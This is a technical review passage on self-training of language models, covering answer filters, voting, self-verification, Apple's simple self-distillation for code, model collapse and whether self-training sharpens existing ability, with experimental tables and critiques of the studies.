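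Without a filter, accuracy collapsed within ten rounds. Many of the wrong answers were too short because the model had dropped digits, so the researchers discarded every answer more than two digits shorter than the longest in its batch. After 60 rounds with this length filter, the model added numbers of up to 70 digits with over 98% accuracy.

Some tasks needed no filter. When the researchers wrote the numbers in addition problems backwards, with the lowest digit first, the model went from adding 16-digit numbers to 100-digit numbers by training on its own unfiltered answers. Each digit of a backwards sum depends on only a few digits of the input, so the model could nearly always solve problems one digit longer than those it had trained on, and its answers were accurate enough to learn from.

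Lee and colleagues also used a vote for multiplication, which was harder. They trained five copies of the model from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four copies gave it. When multiplying a five-digit number by a six-digit one, the copies were right 31% of the time on average, while the answers that passed the vote were right 93.3% of the time. Separately trained copies make different mistakes, so they are less likely than samples from one model to agree on a wrong answer. The drawback is having to train five models. With both the vote and a length filter, the models multiplied nine-digit numbers almost perfectly after 31 rounds. With no filter, accuracy on six-digit numbers was 13.7% after seven rounds.

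#### Errors of the right length

A length filter can't catch wrong answers of the right length, and these can do more damage than obviously wrong ones. When Lee and colleagues deliberately put errors into the training data for backwards addition, answers with a digit dropped or changed by one hurt later rounds more than random numbers of the correct length. These are also the mistakes the model makes by itself, since most of its wrong digits are off by one.

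Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, repeated the length-filtered addition experiment with a model trained on sums of three to seven digits. It learned to add nine-digit numbers in the first round and then made no progress in 15 more. From ten digits on, most of its answers were wrong but had the right length, so the filter could not remove them. Lee and colleagues' filter only had to remove a minority of short answers because their model, unlike this one, could reliably add numbers slightly longer than those it had trained on.

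#### Why a filter can make little difference

Shin and colleagues' own method builds the answer to a hard problem from the model's answers to easier ones. To add 1133 and 2244, the model adds 11 + 22 and 33 + 44, and a program joins 33 and 77 into 3377. Joining fails when a lower block produces a carry. For 1160 + 2245, the pieces are 33 and 105, which join into 33105 instead of 3405. The filter rejects any problem in which the sum of a lower block has an extra digit, so it works without the right answer.

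In another task, the model must find the longest run of a repeated digit in a string. A program joins two strings and takes the longer of the two runs the model reported. This fails when a run continues across the join, so the filter rejects pairs in which the last digit of one string equals the first digit of the other.

| | Longest run | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong training answers, unfiltered | about 6% | 61% to 84% |
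| Wrong training answers, filtered | 0.2% to 1.2% | 0.1% to 2.4% |
| Accuracy before self-training | 59.8% | 0% |
| After training on the model's direct answers | 75.9% | 0% |
| After training on joined answers, unfiltered | 97.0% | 33.5% |
| After training on joined answers, filtered | 97.6% | 93.7% |

The filter raised accuracy by 60 points on addition and 0.6 points on the longest-run task, averaged over problems longer than those in the initial training. In the longest-run task, two random digits match only one time in ten, and a match doesn't always make the answer wrong, so about 94% of the unfiltered answers were already right. A perfect filter could have raised that share by only about six points. On addition, most of the unfiltered answers were wrong, and nearly all the errors came from carries that the filter could detect.

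The 97.6% also obscures a failure that filtering didn't fix. Joining two strings never produces a correct example of a run longer than the longest run in either piece, and the filter can only remove the wrong examples. On test strings where a run across the middle was three digits longer than the longest run in either piece, accuracy was close to zero with and without the filter. Carries were less of a problem, because the model still saw them inside the blocks and could apply them across a join.

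A structural check can also have no effect. In a task where the model wrote chains of Bash commands, Shin and colleagues checked only that each chain had valid syntax, and the check rejected none of the 42,556 chains. Training still worked well because 91% of the joined chains in the first round were correct, compared with 8% when the model wrote the whole chain at once. Joining the chains from parts prevented most of the errors that a filter would otherwise have had to remove.

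### The model as its own judge

Filtering by vote, like filtering with an answer key, keeps solutions that reach the right answer by luck. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, tested vote filtering on graduate-level science questions. Among the solutions whose answers had the most votes, the reasoning was correct much less often than the answer. They suggest that a model trained on these solutions can pick up false beliefs, such as that water boils at 32°C.

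Their remedy is to ask the model whether a piece of reasoning is correct and use the probability that it answers "true" as a score. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with DPO to prefer high-scoring solutions. Training on votes raised average accuracy on four tests, with one attempt per question, by 1.7 points for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen. Training on the reasoning score raised it by 2.7 and 3.9 points, about one point more for each model.

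#### Three checks and a unanimous vote

*Self-Verified Distillation* relies on the model's judgment alone. Its questions come from a public collection with 53,125 mathematics, 26,041 science and 9,168 programming problems, without their answers. The model samples *n* solutions to each question and puts every solution through three checks:

1. **Cycle consistency.** The model sees only the solution and guesses which question it answers. A second prompt then asks whether the guess matches the real question.
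2. **Factual errors.** The model looks for wrong facts, calculations or logic. The prompt tells it to accept a statement when unsure.
3. **Total correctness.** The model works out its own solution for comparison and accepts only a complete answer that is at least 95% correct.

The cycle check is meant to catch candidates like the one that treats "13 fewer" as "13 more" but gets every sum right. The question guessed from that solution would probably say that Bella buys 13 more rose stamps than truck stamps, which doesn't match the original.

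The model repeats each check *v* times, and a single "no" rejects the solution. With *v* = 5, a solution needs 15 favourable verdicts. If several solutions to a question pass, only the first goes into the training set. Training on every accepted solution reduced the gain on the mathematics tests from 8.4 points to 4.9, perhaps because easy questions then took up more of the data.

The table shows how the score of Qwen3-4B changed, in points, averaged over two test sets per subject.

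| Samples *n*, repeats *v* | Mathematics | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | +2.4 | +3.3 | −1.6 |
| 1 sample, 1 repeat | +3.2 | +3.7 | +1.6 |
| 1 sample, 3 repeats | +3.6 | +3.8 | +4.1 |
| 1 sample, 5 repeats | +1.5 | +2.6 | +4.0 |
| 4 samples, 1 repeat | +3.2 | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| 4 samples, 3 repeats | +4.4 | +6.6 | +1.0 |
| 4 samples, 5 repeats | +3.7 | +2.9 | +2.3 |
| 8 samples, 1 repeat | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.4 |
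| 8 samples, 3 repeats | +4.1 | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| 8 samples, 5 repeats | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |

Filtering mattered most for code. Training on unfiltered solutions lowered the scores on the two code tests from 45.1% to 43.0% and from 37.5% to 36.4%, while filtering with eight samples and five repeats raised the original scores to 49.0% and 41.9%. In mathematics and science, unfiltered solutions helped, and some of the weaker filters did no better. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation* reports a large gain from training on unchecked code, so unfiltered code doesn't always lower scores.

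#### Strict judging with few samples

With the verifier from the earlier examples, which approves a correct solution 90% of the time, three independent and unanimous verdicts keep 73% of the correct solutions, but fifteen keep only 21%. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, the chance of getting at least one correct solution through the filter is:

| | 1 repeat of each check | 5 repeats of each check |
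|---|---|---|
| 1 sample | 44% | 12% |
| 8 samples | 99% | 65% |

With one sample, the strict filter would leave most problems out of the training data, but eight samples would recover much of the loss. The mathematics results fit this pattern. Going from three repeats to five cut the gain from 3.6 points to 1.5 with one sample, but raised it from 4.1 to 8.4 with eight. With one sample, the science gain also fell, while the code gain barely changed. Repeated verdicts from the same model are unlikely to be independent, so in practice strict judging should lose fewer problems and improve precision less than this calculation suggests.

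Single entries in the grid are noisy. One of the two mathematics tests, AIME 2026, has 30 problems. The model scored 61.0% on it with eight samples and three repeats and 69.3% with five repeats, a difference of two or three problems. Many entries support the general advantage of filtering for code, but only one supports the advantage of the strictest setting in mathematics.

With eight samples and five unanimous repeats, the gain in mathematics was 8.4 points using the three checks and 4.9 points using a single prompt that asked whether the solution was correct. The paper attributes the difference to splitting the judgment into several checks. But the three checks also collected 15 verdicts per solution instead of 5, so some of the improvement may come from extra strictness. With three repeats, which collect nine verdicts, the three checks gained 4.1 points, slightly less than the single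 prompt. A developer with a limited budget could reasonably start with the single prompt.

### Judging better than generating

All these substitutes require the model, or the check, to pick out correct solutions more reliably than the model produces them. Song and others formalized this idea in 2025 as the generation-verification gap. Shafayat and colleagues define it by comparing generation accuracy, the chance that one sampled solution is right, with verification accuracy, the chance that the solution a verifier picks from *n* samples is right. The gap is positive if verification accuracy is higher.

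This is closely related to the requirement that a filter accept right solutions at a higher rate than wrong ones. Picking one solution per problem gives every problem equal weight, so verification accuracy is roughly the precision of the resulting set.

*Self-Verified Distillation* makes it possible to compare the gap with the gain from training. In one experiment, the untrained model wrote up to eight solutions to each test problem, and its own checks chose which to submit. The improvement over a single attempt measures the gap. These are averages over the two mathematics tests, in points:

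| Model | Gain when its checks pick the answer | Gain after training, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Among the three models, those with larger gaps gained more from training. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and the gap can't fully explain the gains, since Qwen3-4B gained 2.4 points from unfiltered mathematics solutions. Picking an answer this way takes up to 168 model calls per problem, while a trained model achieves a similar improvement with one call.

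Training on solutions chosen by a vote also tends to close the gap between verification accuracy and generation accuracy. As the model's solutions to a problem come to agree, the vote accepts all of them, as a verifier with persistent errors does, and verification accuracy falls until it matches generation accuracy.

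## Training on unchecked outputs

A developer without an answer key can also train on everything the model writes. The strongest evidence for this comes from an Apple paper, *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. The researchers sampled one solution from the model for each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems, removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest without running any of the programs. They call this method simple self-distillation.

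A model learns nothing on average from training on its own ordinary samples, so the Apple researchers changed how they sampled. For most models they raised the temperature above 1, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, and then truncated the distribution. Top-k sampling kept only the 20 most likely tokens, and top-p sampling then kept the smallest group of those that held 80% or 95% of the probability. After training, they picked a new temperature for evaluation.

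All six models improved on both versions of LiveCodeBench. Version 6 has 131 problems from February to May 2025, and version 5 has 374 slightly older ones. The last column compares the trained model with the untrained one at its best evaluation temperature.

| Model | Sampling temperature | pass@1, version 6 | pass@1, version 5 | Lead over best untrained setting, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
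| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 | 42.4% → 55.3% | 45.8% → 54.3% | 11.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 | 34.0% → 41.5% | 34.3% → 45.7% | 5.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2 | 69.1% → 74.4% | 67.6% → 70.7% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | 12.7% → 16.2% | 12.7% → 13.5% | – |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 | 54.5% → 57.8% | 59.6% → 63.1% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 | 66.1% → 68.2% | 69.1% → 69.9% | 1.1 |

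The models that answer without long reasoning, except Llama, gained the most. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's chance of solving a hard problem at least once in five tries (pass@5) also rose from 31.1% to 54.1%, so training did not make its answers more uniform.

The GPT-OSS result on version 6 can't be right as printed. The reported overall gain is 5.3 points, but the gains on easy, medium and hard problems are 3.3, −0.8 and 1.7, and an average can't be higher than the largest number in it. If the breakdown is correct, the overall gain is between one and two points.

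Ordinary changes to decoding settings would not, on their own, have produced the gains on the Qwen models. When the researchers tried many temperatures on the untrained Qwen3-30B-Instruct, its pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) similarly found, across eight decoding methods and six benchmarks, that changing a method's settings usually made answers more probable under the model but not reliably more accurate.

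### Forks and locks

The Apple researchers explain the gains by dividing the positions in a program into two kinds. At a lock, only one token is right. At a fork, several tokens lead to different good solutions. Their example is a sorting function, and this is a version of it:

```python
def sort(items):
    if len(items) <= 1:
        return items
    mid = len(items) // 2
    left = sort(items[:mid])
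    right = sort(items[mid:])
    return merge(left, right)
```

The start of the fourth line is a fork, where `mid` leads to a merge sort, but `pivot` would lead to a quicksort and `smallest` to a selection sort. The fifth line has a lock after `items[:`, where only `mid` makes sense.

A high temperature helps at the fork, because the model is more likely to try other algorithms when its most probable one doesn't suit the problem. It hurts at the lock, because it gives wrong tokens more probability. A developer has to set one temperature for the whole program, so any setting is a compromise between the two.

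Sampling at a high temperature and then truncating affects the two positions differently. The probabilities below are illustrative, but the settings (temperature 1.6, top-k 20, top-p 0.8) are those used for Qwen3-30B-Instruct.

| | Fork, fourth line | Lock, fifth line |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | `mid` 60%, `pivot` 20%, `smallest` 14%, four wrong tokens 6% | `mid` 97%, four wrong tokens 3% |
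| At temperature 1.6 | 43%, 22%, 17%, wrong tokens 17% | `mid` 84%, wrong tokens 16% |
| After truncation | 52%, 26%, 21%, wrong tokens 0% | `mid` 100% |

The last row shows what the training data contain, and so what the model learns. The model becomes less certain at the fork and completely certain at the lock, although nobody checked whether any program was correct.

#### The three terms of the loss

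The same effect appears in the training loss. Let S be the set of tokens that survive truncation at some position, and T the sampling temperature. The researchers show that the average loss at that position is

−log K + (1 − T) · H + T · D + a constant

K is the total probability the model in training gives to the tokens in S. H, the Rényi entropy of order 1/T, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability within S. For probabilities pᵢ, it is log(Σ pᵢ^(1/T)) / (1 − 1/T). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the token frequencies in the training data and the model's distribution within S at temperature T.

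At the lock, S contains only `mid`, so H and D are both zero. The loss can fall only if K rises from 0.97 towards 1, which takes probability away from the wrong tokens. At the fork, K also rises, from 0.94. But 1 − T is −0.6, so the loss also falls as the three algorithms become more equally likely. D grows from zero as this happens, which raises the loss, and the two effects balance at the 52%, 26% and 21% in the table.

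At a temperature of 1 with no truncation, K is 1, the second term disappears and D is already at its minimum, so there is nothing to learn. At a temperature below 1, the second term changes sign and training raises the probability of the model's most likely option at each fork.

None of these terms measures correctness. The method works if low-probability tokens are usually mistakes. If solving a problem requires an unusual token that truncation removes, training makes the model even less likely to generate it.

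#### A toy model

The researchers tested the idea on a small artificial task where they could compute the chance of success exactly. A correct path has one fork and three locks, and the first step already favours a wrong token. The original model's best success rate is 8.3%, at a temperature of 0.64. After self-distillation, the best rate is 13.8%, at a temperature of 2.09. The probability of the correct token at each lock rises from 75% to 95%, so the model can explore at the fork with less risk of failing at the locks.

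The real models changed in similar ways. After training, Qwen3-30B-Instruct put more probability on its top few tokens. Raising the evaluation temperature also affected it more, because several good tokens survived truncation, whereas the untrained model usually had only one.

### Learning from samples without code

If the gains come from reshaping token probabilities, they should remain when the sampled programs are very poor. The Apple researchers tested this by sampling from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at a temperature of 2 with no truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code, and many others turned into a mixture of languages partway through. The final training loss was 11.29, close to the 11.9 expected from guessing at random among Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens.

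After training on this text, the model's pass@1 rose from 42.4% to 48.1% and its pass@5 from 53.5% to 64.0%. These figures are somewhat too high because they are the best of 100 combinations of training checkpoint and evaluation temperature, scored on the test problems themselves. But the improvement is unlikely to be a fluke, since 62 of the 100 combinations beat the untrained model and those next to the best scored within a point or two of it. The improvement disappeared at evaluation temperatures of 1.3 and above.

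This is strong evidence that correct programs aren't necessary for a gain. It says little about whether they would add to one.

### What the Apple experiments leave open

Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a model trained on the same samples with the incorrect ones removed. The only baseline is the untrained model, so the results show that unchecked data can beat no training, but not whether it can match checked data.

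The Apple researchers also searched for good temperatures on LiveCodeBench version 6, their main benchmark, and describe no separate validation set. Choosing settings on the test problems inflates the score. The inflation is probably modest, because the gains average 4.7 points on version 5 and 5.8 on version 6, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained more on version 5 than on version 6.

For two models, the sampling settings also differ in ways that could produce a gain without any learning. At evaluation, the untrained GPT-OSS sampled from all tokens, while the trained version used truncation. The trained Llama used top-k truncation and a lower temperature than the untrained one.

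The theory leaves open the possibility of matching self-distillation without training. In the toy task, the trained model is defined as the original model's distribution with the training temperature and truncation applied. A decoder could apply those settings to the original model at every token, then apply the evaluation settings to the result, and succeed 13.8% of the time. The researchers argue that a decoder with a single temperature can't match self-distillation, and they tested only such decoders on the real models.

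The experiment with gibberish is harder to explain. By the researchers' equations, if the model had copied its data perfectly, sampling from it at the chosen temperature of 0.9 would be the same as sampling from the untrained model at 1.8, which requires no training. The gain must come from the model copying its data imperfectly, or from decoding settings that the researchers didn't test on the untrained model.

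Training only on programming problems also lowered some of the smaller models' scores. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME and from 47.5% to 31.7% on a shell-scripting test. Llama fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on the AIME, often because it wrote a block of code instead of a number. The 30-billion-parameter models' scores changed by no more than about two points on nearly every test.

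### Results from other teams

Apple has published the trained 4-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face's *SimpleSD 4B instruct* page, so anyone can repeat the evaluation. The scores on that page are Apple's own, and nobody seems to have repeated the whole recipe independently.

The closest attempt is by Hao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection*, who used an adapted version as a baseline for their own method. They also fine-tuned each model on its plain raw outputs. These are the pass@1 scores on MBPP:

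| Model | Untrained | Plain raw outputs | Adapted self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17.0% | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.5% | 38.7% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.8% | 67.6% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.4% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.4% | 38.0% | 31.4% |

The adapted method lowered the scores of three of the five models. On GSM8K it also lowered three models' scores, including Qwen2.5-7B's, which fell from 49% to 28%. These results are a weak test of the Apple recipe, since MBPP's short functions have fewer forks than competition problems and the researchers were comparing the recipe with their own method. But they are a good reason to doubt that the gains carry over to other tasks without new tuning. The effect of training on plain raw outputs varied widely between models, raising one's MBPP score by almost 12 points and lowering another's by almost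 20.

*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) compares filtered and unfiltered data more directly. The model revised its own solutions to Countdown puzzles and then trained on the revisions. Training on all of them gave a pass@1 of 52.9%, which was worse than the original model's first attempts. Training only on the correct ones gave 63.0%.

Training on unchecked text can also help when the text isn't a solution. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a model tried to fix software bugs, wrote an explanation of how each attempt went, and was trained only on the explanations, which nobody checked. Qwen3.5-4B's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports, rose from 44.2% to 49.2%, compared with 48.0% for GRPO. Tests still influenced the training data, because the researchers used only problems that the model sometimes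 solved. The source of the gain is unclear, since the zero-gradient result should apply to explanations too unless the sampling settings altered them.

A richer prompt can provide the training signal instead. In *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate a copy of themselves whose prompt also contained related worked questions. Training on every question raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on a mixture of subjects from 65.4% to 67.1%. Training on only the 20% of questions where the copy's answers were most consistent gave 64.9%, so selecting questions without a verifier can be worse than using every question.

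Meta had reported the opposite for unchecked code in its 2024 technical report on the Llama 3 models. Its models with 8 and 70 billion parameters improved a lot when trained on code from a larger model, but training the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own output did not help and could make it worse. Meta's engineers therefore checked each program with a parser, a linter and unit tests, asked the model to repair the failures, and kept only examples that passed. About a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first and then repaired.

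That observation fits the algebra. It would contradict the Apple results only if Meta had also shifted the temperature and truncation, and Meta's report does not describe such an experiment.

### Why two 2026 studies disagree

*Self-Verified Distillation* provides the most direct conflict. Its unfiltered version of Qwen3-4B got worse at code, while both of Apple's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models got better. The two studies differ in almost every setting:

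| | Apple, instruct model | Apple, thinking model | *Self-Verified Distillation*, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | Qwen3-4B |
| Sampling temperature | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Truncation | top-k 20, top-p 0.8 | top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | top-p 0.95 |
| Training problems | about 10,000, competitive programming | the same | 9,168, including code golf |
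| Training steps | 2,500 of 32 examples | 300 of 32 | 4,000 of 64 |
| Peak learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Passes through the data | about 8 | about 1 | about 28 |
| Evaluation temperature, untrained → trained | 0.7 → 1.1 | 0.6 → 0.7 | no separate setting given |
| Problems used for tuning | LiveCodeBench version 6 | the same | LiveCodeBench version 2 |
| Change on version 5 | +11.4 points | +3.5 | −2.1 |
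| Change on version 6 | +7.5 | +3.3 | −1.1 |

The number of passes is the number of steps times the examples per step, divided by the number of problems. For the last column, this assumes one solution per problem.

The fairest comparison is with Apple's thinking model, because the Qwen3-4B in *Self-Verified Distillation* also reasoned at length before answering. In that comparison, the gap between the studies is about five points, much smaller than the 13-point headline result suggests. The scores still aren't directly comparable, because the studies use slightly different dates to define the two benchmark versions.

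The sampling settings probably explain why the unfiltered model did not improve. A temperature of 0.8 makes the model favor its top choices more at forks, rather than less, and a top-p of 0.95 cuts off less of the tail than 0.8 does. Apple's tests without truncation worked best when the sampling temperature times the evaluation temperature was about 1.2. If *Self-Verified Distillation* also evaluated at 0.8, its product would be 0.64. But the settings can't fully explain the result, because Apple's Llama model also sampled at 0.8 and still gained a little.

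Training intensity better explains why the model got worse. With 28 passes and a learning rate four times as high, a model can start to memorise individual solutions, including wrong ones. The zero-gradient result doesn't rule this out, because it applies to fresh samples, not to the same sample seen 28 times. The other subjects in *Self-Verified Distillation* fit this explanation. The unfiltered model made about 5 passes through the mathematics problems and 10 through the science problems, and its scores rose in both.

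Heavy training is not harmful in itself. Eight of the nine filtered versions beat the unfiltered one on both tests, even though the filtered sets of code were smaller and the model saw each solution even more often. This suggests that filtering matters more as the model comes closer to copying its data. Under Apple's lighter training, the model mostly absorbed the change in token probabilities, and the mistakes in individual programs mattered less.

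The evaluation settings could also explain part of the gap. Apple chose a new temperature for each trained model, a step its researchers consider essential to the method. A developer who trained the same way but kept the old settings would probably see a smaller gain.

#### An experiment that would decide

A test that varied only the sampling settings and the filter could settle the matter. It could follow the design in *Phantom Gains*, where Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B on solutions chosen in different ways but kept the problems, the amount of data and the evaluation the same. They also evaluated an untrained copy to measure the noise.

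To answer this question, the developer would sample many solutions to each problem from one model, once at a temperature of 1 without truncation and once with Apple's settings. For each setting, one copy of the model would train on a random solution to each problem, and another on a random one that passes the problem's tests. All four copies would train for the same number of steps on the same problems, limited to those with a passing solution at both settings. The developer would repeat the comparison with several seeds and with both light and heavy training.

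Each copy and the untrained model would be evaluated at the temperature that works best for it, chosen on problems outside the final test. The untrained model should also be tested with the decoder that truncates twice. If it then matched the copy trained on random solutions at Apple's settings, the training would have added nothing.

The key number is the gap between the filtered and random copies at Apple's settings. A gap near zero would mean that the filter is unnecessary once the sampling is right. A gap as large as the one at a temperature of 1 would mean that the two methods improve different things and that a developer with a verifier should use both. The larger gap seems more likely because truncation removes only low-probability tokens, while a unit test can reject a wrong algorithm that the model generates with high probability.

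## Repeating the loop and checking that the gain is real

An improved model writes correct solutions more often, so a developer can sample from it, filter again and retrain. The table shows scores after each round with a strict filter. Costello and colleagues ran the mathematics and contest programming experiments, and Zhou and colleagues ran the video game experiments.

| Model and measure | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
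|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K, pass@1 | 41.9% | 52.5% | 56.0% | 56.9% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K, pass@20 | 76.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K, pass@1 | 66.4% | 81.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, CodeContests, pass@1 | 5.1% | 7.3% | 7.6% | 7.9% | – |
| Qwen3-14B, games that launch cleanly | 8.8% | 13.6% | 30.9% | 42.2% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, games that launch cleanly | 3.5% | 6.2% | 9.3% | 17.0% | – |

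The Gemma models made most of their gains in the first round. The fourth round added 0.7 points for Gemma-2-2B, or about three or four test questions. The larger game model gained about 5 points in the first round, 17 in the second and 11 in the third. When Zhou and colleagues retrained it with three new seeds, the rounds averaged 13.3%, 26.4% and 43.7%.

### Why later rounds helped one task more

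One reason is that a game launches only if every script in it parses, so small improvements to each script compound. Suppose a project has ten parts that must all be free of errors. A launch rate of 8.8% would mean that the model gets each part right about 78% of the time, and 42.2% would mean about 92%. A 14-point gain on each part would therefore raise the launch rate by 33 points.

The two studies also handled training data differently between rounds. Costello and colleagues used the same number of solutions in every round, 2,000 for GSM8K and 1,000 for CodeContests. They replaced all the solutions each time, kept no human-written ones and continued training the latest model. Zhou and colleagues kept the 111 reference projects throughout and retrained from the original model in each round. Their set of accepted projects grew from 67 to 123 to 186, covering 48, then 77, then 101 of the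 111 training briefs.

Some of the later gains on games therefore come from having more data. To separate quantity from quality, Zhou and colleagues repeated the first round with the same number of accepted projects, taken from a later model. The launch rate rose from 13.6% to 22.4%, so the later model's projects were also better training examples.

Gemma-2-2B also had less room to improve, since its pass@20 levelled off after one round. The game model could already launch a project for 84% of the test briefs within 32 tries, but fewer than one try in ten succeeded, so it could still become much more reliable.

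The filter checked only whether a project launched, so repeating the loop mostly improved launches and did much less for the other qualities of a good game. According to a blind judge, the share of projects that both launched and did what the brief asked rose from 5.0% to 14.4% over the three rounds. Among projects that launched, the share that also followed the brief fell from about 57% to 34%.

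In Zhou and colleagues' contest programming task, a second round raised pass@1 by 2.6 points. Sampling 32 candidates per problem instead of 8 in a single round had raised it by 2.4 points, so the second round gained about as much with half as many samples in total.

More rounds can also lower performance, even with a filter, as they did for Singh and colleagues' programming scores. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports a similar pattern when a reward model, a separate model that scores solutions, filters the training data. Performance rose and then fell when every round used the same amount of data. It rose more steadily when the amount increased each round, though some of those runs also declined after very long fine-tuning.

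### Model collapse

Model collapse is the decline of a model trained repeatedly on its own output or that of its predecessors. Shumailov and others described it in 2024 for models trained on unfiltered text.

One cause is that each round learns from a finite sample. Suppose a model uses a particular method in one solution out of a thousand. A training set of 1,000 solutions has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and the next model will probably use the method even less. Unfiltered sampling has no mechanism for restoring it. Random errors also build up, because each model is trained on its predecessor's output as if it were correct.

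Several 2024 papers, including one by Gerstgrasser and others, found that adding synthetic data to the original data, rather than replacing it, limits model collapse. Zhou and colleagues similarly kept the reference projects. Costello and colleagues kept nothing from earlier rounds and credit their filter with preventing collapse. Their rising scores are consistent with that, but four rounds may be too few for collapse to appear.

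#### When a verifier is good enough

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analysed a simple case in which a model learns to choose between two labels and has unlimited synthetic data. Let t and f again be the shares of right and wrong labels that the verifier accepts. They prove that the trained model becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below

1 / (1 + f/t)

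Above this threshold, the trained model gets every label wrong. Being below it means that more than half of the accepted labels are right. Without a filter, t = f and the threshold is 50%. A verifier that accepts 90% of right labels and 10% of wrong ones raises it to 90%.

The threshold is sharp because there are only two labels and the model learns whichever is more common. A language model trained on written solutions learns to write right and wrong ones in roughly the proportions in its training data. That probably explains why Zhou and colleagues found steady improvement as precision rose, with no threshold.

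Feng and colleagues also show how much a selector can add to what a model already produces. They trained a small model to compute the eigenvalues of matrices and had it list 50 candidate answers for each matrix. The best candidate was within 1% of the truth for 60.4% of matrices, while the model's most probable answer was that close for only 19.2%. In a test on news summaries, Llama-2 selected better training data from its own output than the stronger Llama-3 did, so a stronger model isn't always a better selector.

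#### Where repeated filtering leads

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied many rounds with an imperfect verifier. They used linear regression, in which a model estimates a set of numbers from noisy data. The verifier accepts synthetic data points that are close enough to what its own estimate predicts.

Without a verifier, each round keeps the previous estimate and adds noise. More data reduces the noise, but nothing moves the estimate towards the truth. With a verifier, each round also moves the model's estimate closer to the verifier's, and the two eventually match if the amount of data keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change the final estimate.

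Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 9, the model starts at 13, and each round halves the distance between the model and the verifier. The model's estimates are 13, 11, 10, 9.5, 9.25 and so on. Its error falls from 3 to 0 in two rounds, then rises towards 1. So early gains can be real and still reverse later. The persistent verifier errors described earlier have the same effect.

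Yi and colleagues tested this on a model that draws handwritten digits. The model trained first on 500 real images and then on its own output for 40 rounds. Without a filter, its images degraded badly. With a strong verifier as the filter, they became nearly as good as those from a model trained on 60,000 real images. But the verifier had learned from those 60,000 images, so it brought in information that the model lacked. Verifiers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and with the weakest ones, image quality plateaued early or declined.

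Unfiltered training does not always lead to collapse. Yi and colleagues also trained a small language model for 15 rounds on its own news summaries. With a filter that kept summaries similar to human-written ones, the model improved early and then plateaued. Without the filter, its score fluctuated around its starting value. A developer who sees no collapse after a few rounds therefore can't conclude that the filter prevented it.

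### New ability or better reliability

A rising pass@1 could mean that a model has learned to solve new problems or that it solves familiar ones more often. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that self-training mainly does the second. They call this sharpening, or shifting a model's probability towards the responses it rates most highly itself. Self-training can't create information that the model lacks, but it can make rare good responses more common.

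One method they analyse samples many responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and fine-tunes on it. In their main theory the score is the response's probability under the model. The number of samples needed grows with the average of

1 / π(y*)

where y* is the model's most probable response and π(y*) is its probability. If the model writes y* one time in 20, the term is 20, and if it writes y* one time in 100,000, the term is 100,000. The method can't sharpen the model towards responses it almost never samples. Huang and colleagues show that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid this limit in some cases.

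The theory describes a model that judges its own outputs. An answer key adds information that the model may lack, but a filter can still only select from what the model writes, so a similar limit on rare solutions should apply.

#### More reliable and less varied

Strozzi (2026) tests this in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* by comparing models with few tries and with many. Each task shows two examples of a text edit, such as turning a full name into initials, and the model writes a short program that must also work on hidden examples. An exact interpreter checks the program. Strozzi trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for two rounds on its own correct programs.

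| | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks, starting model | 46.0% | 68.0% |
| Easy tasks, after two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard tasks, starting model | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| Hard tasks, after two rounds | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The trained model did better than the starting model with 8 tries but worse with 64. The result at 64 tries held in all four independent training runs and on both sets of tasks.

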